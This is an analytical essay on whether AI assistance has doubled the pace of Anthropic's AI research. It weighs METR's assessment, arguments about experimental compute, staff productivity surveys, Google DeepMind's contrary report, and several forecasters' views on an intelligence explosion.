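In the second row, doubling the labour alone would have made progress 1.46 times as fast, and the extra compute multiplies that by 1.37, which roughly doubles the pace. On a logarithmic scale, where the two contributions add, AI accounts for 55% of that doubling and compute for 45%. If METR's 80% is the joint effect of the two, AI's share of the acceleration is 0.55 × 80% = 44%, compute's is 36%, and other causes account for the remaining 20%.

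The two rows also imply different predictions for a world without new chips. If AI alone doubled the pace, progress would still have been twice as fast as before had experimental compute stayed on its old trend. In the second case, it would have been only 1.46 times as fast. A complete freeze would slow progress further in both cases, because the old trend already included steep growth in compute.

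### Why the two causes rise together

Tadepalli has no figures for Anthropic's experimental compute. The argument is that a sensible company would have bought more of it.

When AI lets researchers prepare experiments faster, each additional chip becomes more useful because more ideas are waiting to be tested. In the formula, the progress gained from one more chip is proportional to (L/C)^0.55, so if AI doubles labour (L), an additional chip adds 46% more. If the company had been buying chips up to the point where another one was just worth its price, it now has reason to keep buying until compute (C) has doubled too and an additional chip again adds what it used to. The increase in labour therefore causes compute to grow by the same proportion, and it's impossible to tell from a record of the company's progress how much each contributed.

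Revenue from better models also helps pay for the chips that researchers use to improve them. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that more revenue means more money for compute, and that Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year.

METR may have counted the extra experimental compute as part of AI's contribution, since nobody would have had a use for it without AI. Tadepalli considers this a reasonable interpretation. Counting it this way explains Anthropic's year as well as the other way does, but it is misleading as a guide to what AI researchers could do with a fixed stock of chips.

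Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, lists several ways AI's share could be higher, with Tadepalli's answers:

- Additional chips may cost more and more, because the company has to take them from training or from paying customers. It would then buy fewer. But for AI to get 80% of the joint effect, the cost of additional compute would have to rise about 2.5-fold with each doubling.
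- The company may have been slow to move chips to experiments. To give AI 80% of the joint effect, it would have to have made less than a third of the ideal adjustment after a full year. Tadepalli finds this hard to believe of companies that constantly argue over how to divide their chips.
- Labour may matter more than the formula assumes. Epoch AI's estimates point the other way, since staff cost less than research compute. With the share of one third that Ho and Whitfill estimated for labour at OpenAI, AI's part of the acceleration would fall to about 27%.

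The first two answers depend on Anthropic choosing its mix of researchers and chips well, the same assumption that made the estimates from company records for 2014 to 2024 doubtful. The growth in Anthropic's total compute spending doesn't help, because it doesn't show how much went to experiments.

Data on experimental compute from before and after October 2025 would resolve most of this question. Anthropic has begun to publish how it allocates compute, but so far only for a single point in time, which is not enough to tell whether growth sped up. METR expected no significant bottleneck in experimental compute over the next twelve months. Tadepalli agrees, but thinks this is because Anthropic can keep adding chips. If so, METR's forecast is not evidence that a company unable to add chips would also avoid a bottleneck.

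### Staff surveys and lines of code

Anthropic has asked its researchers several times how much AI has increased research labour, and it has also counted the code they produce.

| Measure | Reported gain |
|---|---|
| Heavy users of an earlier model | median 2 times, mean over 3 times |
| Technical staff using Mythos Preview | 4 times |
| Lines of code per engineer per day, second quarter of 2026 | 8 times |
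| Informal polls about the best internal model, October 2026 | about 12 times |

The first row comes from *wunan's shortform*, where it was questioned in the discussion because METR had found that people tend to overestimate how much AI speeds up their work. The mean is well above the median, probably because a few answers were very high. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it measures quantity and not quality. The figure of 12 comes from Slack polls in which employees voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence.

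It is also unclear what people mean when they report such a gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict definition, under which AI makes staff four times as productive if the company would be just as happy with no AI and technical employees who did everything four times as fast, including meetings, reading and thinking. According to the post, Anthropic's models were very unlikely to have achieved this. An engineer who used to spend half the week writing code, and now writes it ten times faster, might truthfully report a tenfold gain. But the whole week's work would still take 55% as long as before, so the overall gain would be only about 1.8 times.

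The gain that staff reported in the polls is also hard to reconcile with the measured progress. In Greenblatt's formula, 12 times the labour would make software progress almost four times as fast if experimental compute had stayed on its old trend, and 12 times as fast if compute had risen in proportion. METR estimates that overall progress is about twice as fast. Either the staff overestimate their gain, Anthropic has added much less compute than Tadepalli's argument implies, or ideas have become much harder to find. More than one of these may be true.

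METR had criticised Anthropic's use of such surveys before. In its February 2026 risk report, the company cited a staff survey as evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research and development. METR (2026) replied that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because it had too few respondents, overly coarse answer options and poor framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of it. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons, including its own tests of the model.

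Those criticisms apply equally to surveys that report large gains. Surveys may be most useful for tracking changes over time, provided the company asks the same people the same question. The four figures in the table come from different groups answering different questions, so even their upward trend is weak evidence.

### Google DeepMind's report of no speed-up

Google DeepMind examined its own research at about the same time and came to a different conclusion. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of research, although AI was automating some components while people remained involved. Such automation does little to speed up research overall if the slowest steps still depend on people or on the supply of chips.

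The contrast between Google and Anthropic is hard to interpret. Anthropic may have had better models for this work, or used them better. Google also assessed itself, while METR examined Anthropic from outside.

A month later, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to disagree with its report. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. By this he meant AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors.

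The two statements can both be true. As ideas get harder to find, a steady pace of progress requires more labour. AI could supply that labour, and so be a major cause of the progress without the pace increasing. More frequent releases would also be consistent with a steady pace, because each model can be a smaller improvement. The October report is better evidence about acceleration, since it addresses that question directly, while the interview gives only a general impression.

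### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. She thinks the doubling implies a far larger change in how fast Anthropic's researchers work, and she reasons in three steps:

1. Capability depends on training compute and on algorithms. If training compute grows at its old rate, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. She puts this at about 2.5 to 3 times, and widens it to 2 to 3 because METR's estimate is uncertain.
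2. Better algorithms take both labour and experiments. If these matter equally and experimental compute stays on its old trend, the increase in labour has to be the square of the increase in progress, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. The gain from AI therefore has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace, and after several months it may need to be about 10 times.

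Cotra compares a tenfold gain to putting researchers in a bubble where ten days pass for every day outside. She doubts that any amount of hiring could have given Anthropic that gain. What she calls a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if better models keep speeding up the researchers who build the next ones.

Tadepalli's argument weakens the second step. If Anthropic increased its experimental compute in proportion to its labour, making algorithms improve two to three times as fast takes only two to three times the labour, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Each further round of acceleration would also need more chips. With a fixed supply of chips, progress could keep accelerating only if better algorithms reduced the compute that experiments need quickly enough.

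The third step also creates a problem for the extrapolation. If AI's contribution has to grow just to keep progress at twice the old pace, it has to grow even faster for progress to keep accelerating. One year of data, with estimates as low as 1.1, can't show that AI's contribution will grow that fast.

The dispute over causes affects whether Anthropic has met a threshold in its safety policy for "dramatically accelerated progress". The threshold requires that progress has doubled and that AI, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs, is a plausible cause. Anthropic wrote in a November securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. That conclusion is less clear if much of the acceleration came from additional experimental compute.

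### Naam on diminishing returns

Naam published his case against an intelligence explosion in September, before METR's assessment. He agrees that AI already helps to improve itself, but argues that sustaining the present pace takes exponentially more resources, and that better AI may be needed just to prevent a slowdown. He also thinks benchmarks exaggerate how well AI performs in real research. His estimate that the feedback loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger is much more pessimistic than that of Cunningham and colleagues, who put the loop at no more than about 60% of the strength it needs. At 60%, less than doubling its strength would be enough.

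Naam also argued that there were no signs of runaway acceleration. METR's finding is the best evidence against that claim, because it includes unreleased models that he could not have seen. It doesn't refute his main argument, because progress can jump to a faster pace when a laboratory first gives its researchers powerful AI, even if the feedback loop is too weak to sustain itself. Rising difficulty would then gradually slow progress again, unless the laboratory kept adding chips or people. If progress kept accelerating through 2027 without faster growth in compute, that would be strong evidence against Naam's account. He admits that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

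### Lambert on friction

Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, also expects AI to become central to AI development without causing an explosion. An explosion requires that models keep improving themselves in a closed loop, that each round bring a larger gain than the last, and that the process not lose efficiency as it goes. He expects friction to undermine all three conditions, so that progress looks closer to linear than exponential.

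Lambert argues that the research AI can automate tends to have a single measurable goal, such as reducing a model's error on a test, while the best researchers make many ideas work together in one model and judge whether the result is useful as well as accurate. He estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially in gaining it without making the model worse at other things. He also expects more duplication and waste as companies assign more agents to a problem.

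METR's evidence doesn't test Lambert's view well, because METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, where he expects AI to help most. When Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on open-ended research, the agents had the kind of trouble he describes.

But research can accelerate despite friction, just as the nuclear reaction in Yudkowsky's comparison can grow despite losing many neutrons. Lambert gives good reasons to expect friction but doesn't estimate how much. People can also combine ideas while AI takes over the coding and testing, which seems to be how Anthropic's researchers work now. This may already have doubled the company's pace. Any further speedup depends on how quickly people can make the remaining decisions and how many experiments the company can run to inform them.
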